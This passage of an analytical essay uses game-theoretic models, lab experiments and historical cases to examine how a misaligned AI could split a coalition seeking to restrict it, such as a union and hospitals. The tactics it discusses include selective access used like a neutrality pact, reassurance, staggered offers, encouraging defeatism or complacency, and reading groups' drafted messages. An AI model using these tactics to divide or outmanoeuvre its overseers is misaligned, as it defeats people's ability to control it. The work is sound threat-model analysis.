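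The attacker first decides whether to move against the victim it values more. That victim gives in or fights. If it fights, the other victim, whom Che and colleagues call the bystander, sees this and decides whether to join. If the bystander stays out, the attacker can attack it afterwards.

Suppose that each of two victims loses 1 if it is conquered and a further 0.3 if it fights, and that the attacker wins 80% of the time against one victim and 20% of the time against both. A victim then expects to lose 0.5 if both fight, 1.1 if it fights alone, and 1 if it gives in, so it is better off fighting only if the other does too.

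Two victims who both know they are targets will always resist together, because the bystander chooses after seeing the first victim fight. Che and colleagues designed the game this way so that any division must come from doubt about the attacker's aims. The bystander loses 0.5 if it joins the fight. If it stays out and is next, it loses 1, so its expected loss from staying out equals the chance that it is next. It therefore stays out if that chance is at most 0.5, its *threshold*.

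The bystander has to estimate this chance from the attack itself. Let $c$ be the cost of an attack, on a scale where no victim is worth more than 1 to the attacker. Suppose that the attacker's two values are independent and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An attacker who expects the first victim to give in will attack unless both victims are worth less than $c$ to it, so it attacks with probability $1-c^2$. It goes on to attack the bystander if both are worth at least $c$, which has probability $(1-c)^2$. Once the first attack has happened, the chance that the bystander is next is

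$$\frac{(1-c)^2}{1-c^2}=\frac{1-c}{1+c}.$$

If an attack costs 0.5, the chance is one third. The bystander stays out, and the first victim gives in because it knows it would fight alone. If an attack costs 0.2, the chance is two thirds, so the bystander would join and the first victim would fight. The attacker foresees this and leaves both alone.

So a higher cost of attacking can make division easier. When the cost is low, many attackers would move against both victims, so the bystander sees the first attack as the start of a campaign. When the cost is high, the bystander can suppose that the attacker had some unusual reason for wanting the first victim. Che and colleagues mention the 2014 annexation of Crimea, which Russia presented as a special case. With the figures used here, nobody attacks while the cost is between 0.2 and one third. Just above one third, the chance of an attack jumps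 to about 89%, then falls as the cost rises, to 75% at a cost of 0.5.

Those percentages assume that the victims divide whenever division is possible. At a cost of 0.5, they could just as consistently expect to stand together, and then no attack would benefit the attacker. In another possible outcome, the victims' response is uncertain, and an attacker who hoped for surrender sometimes meets joint resistance. Che and colleagues interpret Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine this way.

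One risk for an AI that attacks is that its developers will notice and shut it down. Suppose the AI, through the firms that use it, deprives the union of any say over staffing. If everyone believes that this is very risky for an AI, the hospitals may conclude that something peculiar to the union provoked it. They might also blame a software fault, which would be just as reassuring. Close monitoring would still deter many attacks, but people could misread one that happened anyway.

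In the model, however, division becomes harder the more closely the attacker's interest in one victim tracks its interest in the other, because an attack on the first then alarms the bystander more. Che and colleagues contrast this with Hungary's communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who removed his opponents "slice by slice" while each remaining group could regard the last removal as a separate quarrel. If the same AI system serves both the union and the hospitals, its conduct towards one is fairly good evidence about its aims towards the other. Hospitals that understand this should be harder to reassure than Rákosi's rivals were.

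### Reassurance and neutrality pacts

An attacker can also influence the bystander's estimate directly. Che and colleagues consider a truthful public signal that the attacker has a much stronger reason to want the first victim than the second. If the signal is strong enough, it can divide victims who would otherwise have united. A signal that the two are about equally valuable to the attacker can have the opposite effect. A bare assurance from the attacker would be less informative, because the attacker has a motive to lie, but it could still reassure a bystander who wants to feel safe.

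They model that wish too. Suppose the bystander can persuade itself that the danger is half what the evidence suggests, and cares as much about this comforting belief as about its real prospects. Its threshold then rises from 50% to 67%, which is just enough to keep it neutral when an attack costs 0.2. They use *magical thinking* to describe a different mistake, the bystander's belief that staying neutral will itself earn the attacker's goodwill. They cautiously compare this with the hopes of the Netherlands and Belgium before Germany invaded both in May 1940.

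The table adds two kinds of pact to the example. A neutrality pact between the attacker and the bystander imposes a penalty of 0.1 on the attacker if it later attacks the bystander, and on the bystander if it joins the first victim's fight. A defence pact between the victims imposes a penalty of 0.2 on the bystander if it refuses to help. The last two columns again give the results if division happens wherever it is possible.

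| Cost of attack | Pact | Chance that the bystander is next if the first victim gives in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Bystander's choice | Chance of attack on first victim | Chance of attack on bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 67% | 0.67 | 0.50 | Join | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | Neutrality | 51% | 0.51 | 0.60 | Stay out | 96% | 49% |
| 0.5 | None | 33% | 0.33 | 0.50 | Stay out | 75% | 25% |
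| 0.5 | Defence | 33% | 0.53 | 0.50 | Join | 0% | 0% |

The neutrality pact does make the bystander a less attractive target once the first victim has fallen. That alone would not quite stop the bystander from joining the first victim, because 51% is still above the old threshold. But the pact also gives the bystander more to lose by joining, and the two effects together divide the victims. Without the pact, the prospect of joint resistance would have protected the bystander completely. With it, the bystander faces a 49% chance of an attack. Che and colleagues cite the German–Soviet pact of 1939, which made the attack on Poland easier to see as a limited conflict. Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years later.

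Selective access could act as a neutrality pact in both respects. An AI that depends on the hospitals for data or income would lose something by turning on them, and the hospitals would lose their access by joining the union. This may be the closest that an AI without police could come to offering a political licence. The access would not need to be very valuable, because it has to cover only the gap between the hospitals' present estimate of the danger and the estimate at which they would stay out of the union.

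A defence pact could bring the bystander into the fight by penalising it for abandoning the first victim. In the third row of the table, the bystander's estimate is 17 points below its threshold, so any penalty above about 0.17 would be enough, even if it still thought an attack on itself unlikely. A union and a hospital association could make such a pact before either accepted anything from the AI, provided that someone could enforce the penalty.

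The prospect of later protection can discourage victims from defending each other, though. Che and colleagues add a third victim, who may help the second if the attacker reaches it. The more reliable this help is, the less reason the second victim has to defend the first. They think NATO membership could have given some of Ukraine's neighbours less reason to defend it, or at least led Russia to expect this, although they do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the invasion. Similarly, hospitals that trust a regulator to step in if the AI threatens them have less reason to take risks for the union now.

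Che and colleagues use all these historical cases as illustrations and have not tested the model on them. The model also assumes that the bystander knows the odds and calculates them correctly. A hospital board would have only a rough idea of either number in the comparison.

### A movement that has to agree to unite

Park and Tegmark also calculate how likely the divided movement in their model is to beat the AI companies and their allies. Let $m$ be the number of parts the movement has split into, $n$ the number of parts on the other side, and $s$ the other side's strength relative to the movement's. If each side divides its strength equally among its parts, one part of the other side is $\rho = sm/n$ times as strong as one part of the movement. The movement's chance of winning is then

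$$q=\frac{1-\rho^m}{1-\rho^{m+n}},$$

or $m/(m+n)$ if the parts are equally strong.

The formula describes a series of battles along a line, with one part of each side fighting at a time. The movement wins each battle with probability $1/(1+\rho)$. The front moves one step forward after a victory and one step back after a defeat, and the conflict ends when the front reaches either end of the line.

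Suppose the other side is twice as strong as the movement and fully united, so $s=2$ and $n=1$. If the movement is also united, a single battle decides the outcome, and the movement wins it 33% of the time. If the movement splits in two, each half has a quarter of the opponent's strength and wins a battle 20% of the time. The movement can survive losing one battle, because the other half can still push the front back to where it began, but its overall chance of winning is only 24%. With three parts, it would be 17%.

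In this model, a movement can do better split than united if its opponent is weak. Against a united opponent with 0.4 times its strength, the movement would win 71% of the time if united and 74% if split in two. Each extra part gives it another chance after a defeat, and against a weak opponent this is worth more than the strength it loses by splitting. From there on, Park and Tegmark assume an opponent strong enough for full unity to be best. The model might not fit a real movement, since two allied organisations can often campaign at the same time without merging.

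Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would agree to unite. Each member bears a cost once and, if the movement wins, receives a benefit in every later period. Suppose the cost is 1 and the benefit is 1 a year. For a member who discounts the future at 5% a year, winning is worth 20 today. Uniting two halves raises the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points, so it is worth 1.9 to this member, who agrees because that exceeds the cost. Park and Tegmark name five attitudes that would lead a member to refuse. The table shows each attitude as a change to one number in this example.

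| Attitude | Meaning | Change to the example | Value of uniting, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Caring too little about the future | Discounts it at 20% a year | 0.5 |
| Naivety | Underrating the harm from losing, relative to the cost of helping | Values victory at half its worth | 0.95 |
| Collaborationism | Expecting to gain if the other side wins | Counts victory as a loss of 1 a year | −1.9 |
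| Defeatism | Thinking the other side too strong to beat | Believes it is 20 times as strong | 0.5 |
| Complacency | Thinking the other side too weak to worry about | Believes it has a hundredth of the strength | −0.2 |

A defeatist and a complacent member make opposite mistakes but reach the same decision, because each thinks unity would hardly change the result. An AI that advised many groups could therefore divide them without giving them anything, by telling one that resistance was hopeless and another that there was no threat.

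Selective access would bring about naivety or collaborationism more directly, by changing what a group stands to gain. Park and Tegmark define collaborationism by what a member believes, and the belief can be correct. Hospitals that would lose valuable access if the campaign succeeded may be better off if it fails, at least for some years. Trying to persuade them that they have misjudged their interests will then not work, and the rest of the movement would have to offer them something.

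Park and Tegmark also assume that any member can veto a larger coalition. This makes division very easy, because an opponent needs to win over only one member, much as the seller in the contract model needs only one buyer when the newcomer needs both. Most real campaigns, however, can go ahead without a reluctant partner. They lose that partner's strength, but the remaining members can still act together.

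Park and Tegmark offer suggestive evidence. In 2022 many digital artists decided to wait and see whether image generators would threaten their work, and within a year the generators had improved so much that many artists lost income. The Writers Guild of America acted earlier and won contract terms limiting the use of AI after a 146-day strike. Park and Tegmark also collect public remarks by leaders of AI companies that could encourage each of the five attitudes, but accept that these do not prove an intention to divide anyone. They chose the examples to fit the model, so the examples cannot show how often such movements divide for other reasons.

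### Promises from an AI that expects to grow stronger

The seller in the contract model pays when the customer signs, and the pacts described by Che and colleagues carry penalties that everyone assumes will apply. An AI that offers continuing access can only promise it. This creates a *commitment problem*, in which people don't believe a promise because the promiser could later gain by breaking it.

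Suppose that joining the campaign is worth 40 to the hospitals, and that the campaign can succeed only within the next three years, because after that the AI will be too powerful to restrict. The AI offers the hospitals access worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total, if they stay out. But after three years the AI will no longer need them to stay out, and it could end their access without risking restrictions. The hospitals should count on only 30, so they decline. Even an AI willing to give the full 100 to avoid restrictions cannot make this deal if the hospitals have no reason to believe it will keep its promise.

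Che and colleagues present their theory as a complement to work on this problem in war by the political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006). A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may fight now, because nothing will hold the rival to its promises later. By the same logic, a group that expects an AI to outgrow every restriction has a reason to act early. Generous terms do not remove that reason if they depend on the AI's future goodwill.

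Division by doubt can also weaken if everyone expects the attacker to grow stronger. Che and colleagues keep the cost of an attack the same for both victims. Suppose instead that the cost is 0.5 for the first attack, and that everyone expects it to fall to 0.2 before the attacker can turn to the bystander. The chance that the bystander is next then rises from one third to about three quarters. This is well above its threshold for joining the fight, so it joins. An AI that hoped to reassure the hospitals would therefore want them to think it was not going to become much more capable.

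The AI could avoid this problem by paying in advance. It could offer the hospitals 14 a year for the three years in which it needs them. The total of 42 is more than the campaign is worth to them, and they would not have to trust the AI after those three years. But the AI would have to find the money while it was still weak, and it might not have most of its wealth until later. Advance payment also lets the hospitals cheat, because they could accept the last instalment and then join the campaign. If the AI paid only afterwards, it could cheat by keeping that instalment. Smaller and more frequent payments reduce what either side can gain by cheating, but whichever side acts last can still cheat.

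A reputation for keeping promises could also help. An AI that deals with thousands of organisations would lose a lot if cheating one of them made the others stop trusting it. But the others would have to find out about the cheating, and the AI would have to still need them afterwards. If an AI expected to become independent of everyone, its reputation would eventually be worth nothing to it, and organisations that foresaw this would have reason to distrust it beforehand. It is also uncertain whose reputation this would be, because developers retrain and replace their systems. A promise made by one version may not bind the next, even if the earlier version meant to keep it.

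The AI could also give benefits that nobody can take back, such as a published treatment for a disease, a data set that the hospitals may copy, or training for their staff. These remain useful whatever the AI does later, so the hospitals can value them in full. But the AI can't threaten to withdraw them, so hospitals that already have the treatment can join the campaign the next day. Ordinary access gives the AI a hold over the hospitals only because it can end, which is also why they should hesitate to rely on it. An AI might combine the two, starting with a permanent gift that makes an agreement worth accepting and adding a service that it can stop. The gift would still leave the hospitals stronger if they later turned against the AI.

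Even permanent benefits could lose their value while the hospitals still owned everything they had been promised. If an AI became powerful enough, it could make a hospital's data and skills worthless by providing better care elsewhere, or could outbid the hospital for staff and electricity, as Mohseni's bargaining model allows.

All of this restrains an AI only if the people it deals with look that far ahead. A hospital board that regards the system as ordinary software will expect it to behave like an ordinary supplier, which keeps its promises partly because it will always need customers. The board may not ask what happens if the system stops needing them. The commitment problem would then do little to prevent the bargain, and the hospitals would discover the problem only when the AI had no more reason to keep its word.

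## Laboratory experiments on dividing a group

In the models, a group that gains more from a payment than from a joint campaign always takes the payment. In laboratory games, however, some players give up money to oppose a person who is trying to divide them. More of them do so when they can talk in private, and when the person trying to divide them cannot find out who resisted.

### A leader who takes from one player and pays another

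*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) used a game devised by Weingast, in which a leader faces two other players. If he leaves them alone, he earns 6 and each of them earns 8. He can instead take 6 from one of them, the *victim*. Half of this is lost, so the leader receives 3 and gives 1 of it to the other player, the *beneficiary*. The leader then has 8, the beneficiary 9 and the victim 2.

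The two players now decide separately whether to resist. Resisting costs a player 1, even if it fails. If both resist, the leader earns nothing and the players end up with 7 each. If only one resists, the leader keeps his gains. A beneficiary who cares only about her own earnings doesn't resist, because that leaves her with 9 instead of 7, and a victim who expects this has no reason to resist either. Joint resistance would leave the victim 5 better off, more than enough to cover the beneficiary's loss of 2, but the victim cannot pay her in this game.

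The leader can also take 6 from both players at once, which would raise his own earnings to 12. Neither player then has a bribe to lose, and each gains from resisting if the other also resists.

Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions with 378 students at Purdue University and Monash University, and added data on 144 students from their own earlier experiment. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned leaders or victims. In the earlier experiment, players met new partners every round. In the new sessions, they kept the same partners for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or for a random number that averaged eight. In some sessions of each kind, the two players could tell each other whether they intended to resist before they decided. The leader knew about the messages but could not read them, and the messages were not binding.

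Leaders soon learned to divide the other two players by taking from only one of them. In the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated 69% of the attempts to take from both players. After that, 95.5% of all attempts targeted only one player. Lust-Okar would expect something similar, since the two players united when the leader treated them alike.

The table gives averages across sessions, leaving out the first 20 rounds, when players were still learning.

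| How long partners stayed together | Leader took from someone, no messages | Leader took from someone, with messages | Joint resistance defeated a division, no messages | Joint resistance defeated a division, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random, eight on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

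Division usually worked. Even in the conditions most favourable to resistance, joint resistance defeated only about a quarter of the attempts. The table shows averages, but results varied widely between sessions. Among players who could send messages and stayed together for 50 rounds, leaders took from someone in 10% of rounds in one session and in 94% in another. There were only six or eight sessions of each kind, so the size of any difference in the table is uncertain.

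### Turning on the beneficiary who resists

Leaders took from someone clearly less often only when partners stayed together for 50 rounds. The fall in the eight-round games is less certain, and there was no clear fall in games of random length. Staying together ought to make cooperation easier, because a beneficiary who defends the victim today might need the same help tomorrow, and a leader who meets resistance a few times might give up. Weingast's original analysis relied on this kind of reasoning.

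Cason and Mui's explanation is that the leader also remembers who resisted. If a beneficiary resists, the leader can make her the next victim and start paying the previous one. She cannot be sure that the person she defended will defend her, so even a beneficiary who dislikes the arrangement may not resist.

Leaders did turn on beneficiaries who resisted. In nine games of eight rounds each, the leader began by dividing the players and only the beneficiary resisted. In eight of those games, the leader then made that beneficiary the victim. Cason and Mui selected the nine from games in which the leader took from someone in at least six of the eight rounds, so they show how leaders behaved when division lasted. Resistance also sometimes succeeded. In 30 other eight-round games, leaders tried division but had stopped by the end, and a beneficiary had resisted in 26 of them.

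In the games with lasting partners, the beneficiary's refusal could damage the leader most, but she also had the most to fear from refusing. Across all these games, resistance by a beneficiary more than doubled both the odds that the leader would turn on her and the odds that he would leave both players alone. Resistance by the victim alone had no clear effect on either.

Cason and Mui then ran a version of the eight-round game in which the leader couldn't single out a player to punish. The partners stayed together, but the computer reassigned the two players' labels every round. The leader could see that a beneficiary had resisted, but he couldn't tell which player she was in the next round. Without any messages, the share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

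The players who met only once help to explain this rise. With no later rounds, the leader could not retaliate and resisting could not protect anyone in future, and joint resistance defeated 7.1% of divisions. The rate hardly changed when players kept the same partners for eight rounds, which made both possible. It tripled when players stayed together but the leader couldn't identify who had resisted. Targeted punishment seems to have cancelled most of what the players would otherwise have gained from staying together.

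An AI that serves each hospital under the hospital's own name would be able to identify which hospitals had signed a petition. The hospitals could make it harder to single one out by campaigning through their association and voting in secret. This would protect them from losing access as well as from force, although an AI that handled a hospital's records might work out how its director had voted.

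### Private messages

Leaders took from someone less often when players could exchange messages, even when the players met only once. If everyone were selfish, messages would change nothing, because a beneficiary who promised to resist would gain by breaking her promise. Cason and Mui explain the result by supposing that some beneficiaries dislike what the leader is doing enough to pay to stop him. Such a beneficiary still needs to know that the victim will resist too, and the victim needs to know whether the beneficiary he faces is one of them.

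In the games with messages, leaders divided the players 2,312 times. The players never resisted together when neither had announced an intention to resist. They resisted together 2% of the time when only the victim had announced it, 19% when only the beneficiary had, and 59% when both had. The victim alone announced resistance in nearly half of all cases. Victims would be expected to want help, so the beneficiary learned little from their messages, while a promise from the beneficiary was much more informative.

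The players' most recent statements to each other also predicted resistance better than their actions in the previous round. A union trying to win over the hospitals might therefore achieve more by getting them to say privately what they intend to do than by showing again that it is willing to fight.

Free conversation helped much more than a choice between two messages. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, found that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when players could write freely and exchange several messages. The improvement came mostly from the freedom to write, and less from the extra chances to state an intention. Real organisations can write freely to one another, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how often they could resist together.

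They also act as groups, whereas most of these players decided alone. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced every player with a group. Leaders divided their subordinates, and subordinates resisted, as often as when individuals played. Communication again helped to restrain leaders. This makes it less likely that the results depend on individuals acting on impulse, although a group of students has no patients or members to answer to.

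All these messages were safe because the leader could not read them. Cason and Mui point out that leaders therefore have a reason to make their subordinates' conversations observable. They mention China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names, and disputes over whether employers may monitor what staff write about union business. If the hospitals and the union used the same AI system to draft their letters and summarise their meetings, a misaligned system could learn which hospital was willing to resist before the union did. It could then offer that hospital more or threaten to end its access. The experiments give little reason to expect communication to protect people whose messages pass through the system dividing them.

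### A seller who can only pay

In experiments on exclusive contracts, a seller pays buyers to refuse a newcomer who needs both of them, as in the earlier two-buyer example. The seller can divide the buyers this way but cannot take anything from them.

Landeo and Spier (2009) varied whether the seller had to make both buyers the same offer and whether the buyers could exchange non-binding messages. When the offers had to be equal, communication led buyers to shut out the newcomer less often and sellers to offer them more. When the offers could differ, communication led sellers to pay one buyer well and the other little, and exclusion became more common than with equal offers.

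Talking has a different effect here than in the resistance game. It can help buyers who doubt each other, but it gives a fully compensated buyer no reason to refuse. The beneficiary in Cason and Mui's experiment also did better by not resisting, but her bribe was small compared with what the leader took from the victim, which may have made it easier to turn down.

*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) reports results for different ways of making offers. In Copenhagen, 198 students played 20 rounds with changing partners. If the newcomer entered, each buyer earned 500 and the seller 50. If the seller kept the newcomer out, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment she had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus what he paid. Before payments, each buyer therefore lost 335 from exclusion and the seller gained 450, so he could fully compensate one buyer but not both.

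| How the seller made offers | Newcomer kept out | Average payment when this succeeded | Seller's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offers at the same time | 53% | 286 | 143 |
| Different offers at the same time | 59% | 254 | 166 |
| One buyer after the other, first payment public | 81% | 248 | 214 |
| One buyer after the other, first payment secret | 74% | 261 | 194 |

The freedom to make different offers had no clear effect by itself. It helped the seller when the seller could also approach the buyers one after the other. The first buyer then knew that if she refused, the seller could still afford to win over the second. In theory she should have accepted a payment of 1, or even nothing. But first buyers almost never accepted 35 or less, and sellers offered them about 180 on average. Once a first buyer had signed, sellers offered the second about 5.

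A seller who approached both buyers at once could also offer one of them more than 335 and the other almost nothing. Sellers did this in about a quarter of such rounds. It kept the newcomer out only 72% of the time, even though a self-interested buyer should always accept more than 335, and it earned sellers an average of 119. Sellers who offered both buyers moderate sums earned 208, because neither buyer could count on the other to refuse.

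An AI could proceed in the same order, signing up the hospitals first and then telling the union that the campaign no longer had enough support. Boone and colleagues see no efficiency reason for a dominant company to stagger its exclusive contracts, so they advise competition authorities to be suspicious when one does. Staggering would be a weaker warning sign for AI services, since developers often have practical reasons to introduce a service to a few customers at a time.

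### What secrecy hides

The results on secrecy seem to conflict. Landeo and Spier found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the newcomer profitably. Boone and colleagues found that keeping the first payment secret made no clear difference when the seller approached buyers in turn.

Part of the explanation is that these experiments kept different things secret. Landeo and Spier's buyers decided at the same time, so a buyer who could not see the other's offer had no evidence that the other was about to sign. In Boone and colleagues' experiment, the second buyer did not know how much the seller had offered the first, but she still knew whether the first had signed. The seller also knew, and could raise his second offer if the first buyer had refused.

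Whether secrecy weakens a seller is less certain when he approaches all the buyers at once. Boone and colleagues also tested simultaneous offers where each buyer saw only their own. The newcomer stayed out about as often as with open offers, and the seller paid less than when he had to offer every buyer the same amount.

In a 2009 working paper, however, the same three economists had reported that freedom to make different offers increased exclusion only if the seller made them in turn and in secret. Landeo's 2012 review of this research, *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, repeats that result. But all the players in the earlier sessions had begun with equal offers, under which buyers did fairly well. Boone and colleagues suggest that this may have raised the buyers' expectations and made them harder to divide afterwards. In the later experiment each player met only one kind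 of offer, and they treat its results as replacing the earlier ones. If their explanation is right, hospitals and unions that have already won something together should be harder to divide.

These results weaken one of the obstacles that the theory suggested an AI would face. The AI may not have to announce how much it pays the hospitals, because it may be enough for the union to see that they have signed a partnership and left the campaign. But buyers in these experiments could not change their minds after signing, whereas hospitals can return to a campaign they have left.

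### Who makes the offer and who else can speak

Landeo and Spier also found that buyers were more likely to sign when a human seller, rather than a computer, chose the offers. Landeo suggests that a human seller may evoke feelings of fairness and reciprocity that help exclude a faceless rival. Players in Godazgar and colleagues' study also offered less to opponents labelled AI. An AI might therefore win over more critics if human representatives made its offers. The comparison is loose, because the computer in Landeo and Spier's experiment only generated offers and had no aims of its own.

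*Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) added a fourth player, the newcomer, who earned something only if both buyers refused to sign. When the newcomer could write freely to the buyers, exclusion became less common and the seller made more generous offers. Similarly, the patients or workers whom the new rules would protect could appeal directly to the hospitals. Such appeals might save the campaign, or they might only get the hospitals a better offer for leaving it.

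Landeo describes an experiment by Smith (2011) in which every buyer received the same offer. Exclusion became less common as the share of buyers the seller needed to sign increased, but the total number of buyers had no clear effect. This supports the calculation that a coalition is easiest to break when it needs every member.

Excluded critics can affect what cooperative critics are offered, even without speaking to anyone. In an online experiment by Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), a cooperative activist received higher offers when a confrontational activist could do more harm. If an AI's critics behaved similarly, the union's strikes could win the hospitals better terms. The hospitals would then have a reason to welcome the strikes while staying out of them, and an AI that could not limit the strikes by force would have to offer more for the hospitals' cooperation.

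### Small sums and student players

The sums at stake were tiny. Cason and Mui's American participants typically earned between $25 and $40 for about 50 rounds, so the beneficiary's bribe was worth roughly ten cents. In the Copenhagen experiment, the 335 points that a buyer lost through exclusion were worth about 90 euro cents. People may find it easier to stand by a principle when they would lose ten cents than when they would lose a hospital's diagnostic service. But they may also put little effort into resisting such a small injustice.

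Landeo reports that students behave much like other people in games stripped of context, and that larger payments have mixed effects. The choice of participants is therefore less worrying, but the games still differ from a hospital's decision. A hospital director who gives up access is spending other people's money and may be risking patients' health. She has also usually dealt with the union for years, while the players were strangers who had only the information given in the game.

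### How much of the division depended on force

In Cason and Mui's experiment, the leader can make a beneficiary who resists his next victim, which can cut her earnings from 9 to 2. An AI without force would lack this power. If the leader could only stop paying her, her earnings would fall from 9 to 8, which is what she would earn if he left everyone alone. The leader also funds the bribe with what he takes from the victim, whereas an AI would have to own or produce whatever it gave away.

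The games between players who met only once suggest that a leader can sometimes divide a group without being able to punish it later. When players could not exchange messages, joint resistance defeated only 7.1% of the leaders' attempts. A small payment, the cost of resisting and uncertainty about what the victim would do were enough to keep most beneficiaries from resisting. But these beneficiaries were slightly better off than if the leader had done nothing, and they had no reason to fear him in later rounds. Hospitals that themselves wanted protection from the AI would have more to gain from joining the union.

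The contract experiments come closer to the case of an AI without force, because the seller can offer only money. But the experimenter enforces every deal. If a buyer could take 180 for signing and then help to bring in the newcomer anyway, she would end the round with 680. The sellers' success rates of 53% to 81% therefore probably overstate what an AI could achieve with agreements that no court would enforce.

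None of these experiments tested whether someone can divide a group using only benefits he can withdraw. Cason and Mui's game could be adapted to test this. The leader would own a stock of benefits and pay one player each round. He could stop paying, but he could not take anything from anyone. Both players would gain from a rule that limited the leader, and the player he paid could accept the money and still vote for the rule.

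## Governments and states that divided opponents with rewards

Players in the experiments could gain or lose only small sums, whereas a politician who joins a rival's government, or a state that distances itself from its allies, may gain a ministry, a budget or territory. Such cases are better evidence of what large rewards can do, but almost everyone who offered these rewards also commanded police or an army.

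### Cabinet posts for opponents

Presidents who fear losing the next election sometimes bring opposition politicians into the cabinet. Arriola, DeVaro and Meng (2021) argue in *Democratic Subversion* that this helps a president less by winning over the new minister's voters than by dividing the rest of the opposition. Other politicians see that opponents can get posts. Each then runs for president separately to show how many votes he or she could bring to a bargain, even though an alliance would have a better chance of winning.

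In their model, a president faces two opposition candidates at every election. They can run separately or form an alliance in which one stands for president and the other gets a cabinet post if they win. The president is more likely to win if they run separately. If the president wins, he fills one cabinet post. Giving it to an outsider has a downside for him because his own party wanted the post.

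Suppose, with invented figures, that the president wins 80% of the time against separate opponents and 60% of the time against an alliance. The junior partner in an alliance then has a 40% chance of a post. She gets nothing if the president wins, because any post he offers goes to the alliance's leader. If she runs alone against a president who always appoints an outsider, she has the same 40% chance of a post, this time from him, and a 10% chance of becoming president herself. She therefore runs alone, which is enough to prevent the alliance. If the president never appointed outsiders, running alone would give her only the 10% chance of the presidency.

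Now suppose that a term in office is worth 10 to the president and that giving the post away costs him 3. If he never does so, he faces an alliance every time and can expect 2.5 terms, including the present one, worth 25 in all. If he always does so, he can expect five terms worth 7 each, or 35. Let $R$ be the value of a term, $d$ the cost of appointing an outsider, and $p_S$ and $p_U$ his chances of beating separate and united opponents. Appointing outsiders is worthwhile when

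$$\frac{R-d}{1-p_S} > \frac{R}{1-p_U}.$$

A stronger president, who would beat an alliance 75% of the time, can expect four terms worth 40 without giving anything away. Weak presidents should therefore use the tactic most.

The president promises nothing before the election, and opponents judge him by whom he appointed last time. This works only because another election always follows. If everyone knew that an election was the last, the president would keep the post for his own party, and nobody would run alone in the hope of getting it. An AI that expected a single decisive campaign over its powers would be unable to promise rewards credibly for the same reason. But if such campaigns recurred, giving a partnership to one former opponent might lead many other critics to hold back in the hope of being next.

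### What happened in African elections

Arriola and colleagues test the argument on presidential elections in 35 sub-Saharan African countries between 1990 and 2016. About 62% of the incumbents had appointed at least one opposition politician to the cabinet before the election. The elections had 8.6 candidates on average. Those that followed such an appointment had 3.9 more than the others, or 1.9 more after adjusting for party strength, electoral rules, ethnic diversity, income and several other differences. The pattern also held when they excluded candidates who won less than 1% of the vote.

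As the model predicts, weaker presidents gave opponents a larger share of cabinet seats. A president re-elected with 80% of the vote then gave opponents about 15% of the seats, while one re-elected with 60% gave them about 25%. Among the weaker presidents, those who had appointed opponents were more likely to win the next election.

Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, won in 1992 with only 40% of the vote and then appointed eight opposition politicians. He made further appointments after later elections. Between 1992 and 2011, the number of opposition candidates rose from five to 22, and the median candidate's share of the vote fell from 4% to less than 1%.

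These comparisons cannot prove that the appointments caused the fragmentation, because presidents chose whom to appoint and when. Arriola and colleagues did rule out some simpler explanations. The result changed little when they adjusted for the number of candidates at the previous election, and the pattern appeared even among countries whose parties were all fairly weak. They also calculate that unmeasured differences between the elections would have to matter 6.7 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

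The number of candidates is also a limited measure of division. A candidate who runs alone may criticise the president as loudly as before, and helps him only by splitting the opposition vote. Groups that campaign for new rules do not compete for a fixed number of votes. If the hospitals and the union lobbied separately for the same restrictions, each might still add to the pressure on legislators, so an AI would gain less from keeping them apart than a president gains from separate candidates. It would gain more if the groups demanded incompatible rules.

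Arriola and colleagues stress that the tactic requires no violence or rule-breaking, only that opposition parties are allowed to compete and that the incumbent starts with an advantage. They expect elected leaders in democracies to use it too. They found almost no correlation between opposition appointments and fraud or violence at elections, and their main result held after they adjusted for both. In Benin, one of the more democratic countries in the study, President Mathieu Kérékou ran for re-election in 2001 against one of his own ministers, Bruno Amoussou. Amoussou came fourth of 17 candidates and returned to the cabinet.

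Giving opponents government posts can also strengthen them. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi brought the opposition leader Raila Odinga into the cabinet in 2001. Over the next 15 months, Odinga's party gave about $5,500 a month to local fundraising rallies, which Kenyan politicians used to win support, up from a little over $3,000. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade served in President Abdou Diouf's cabinet and then defeated Diouf in the 2000 presidential election.

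The politicians were unusually easy to tempt because few had another source of money. Opposition parties in these countries seldom pay for their candidates' campaigns, and voters often expect gifts. A hospital association funded by its members' fees could refuse more easily.

### Supporters who punish a deal

*Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (Buckles, 2017) argues that activists help an opposition leader get an offer from the ruler, such as a government post, and also make it harder to accept. A ruler has no reason to reward a party that cannot threaten him, so the leader needs some activists to receive an offer at all. But activists dislike deals with the regime and may abandon a leader who makes one. The more the leader depends on them, the more the ruler must offer, until no offer is large enough.

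In the simplest version of the model, $\varphi$ measures the strength of the party's activists on a scale from 0 to 1. A leader who protests keeps her position with probability $\varphi$, and one who makes a deal keeps it with probability $1-\varphi$. Let $b$ be what she gains from protest in each period after costs, and $\delta$ the weight she gives to the next period. The smallest offer she will accept is

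$$x=\frac{b(1-\delta+\delta\varphi)}{1-\delta\varphi}.$$

Suppose protest is worth 0.65 to an opponent, everything the ruler could give her is worth 1, and she values the next period half as much as this one. If $\varphi$ is 0.25, she will accept 0.46. If it is 0.75, she wants 0.91, and if it is 0.9, she wants more than the ruler can give.

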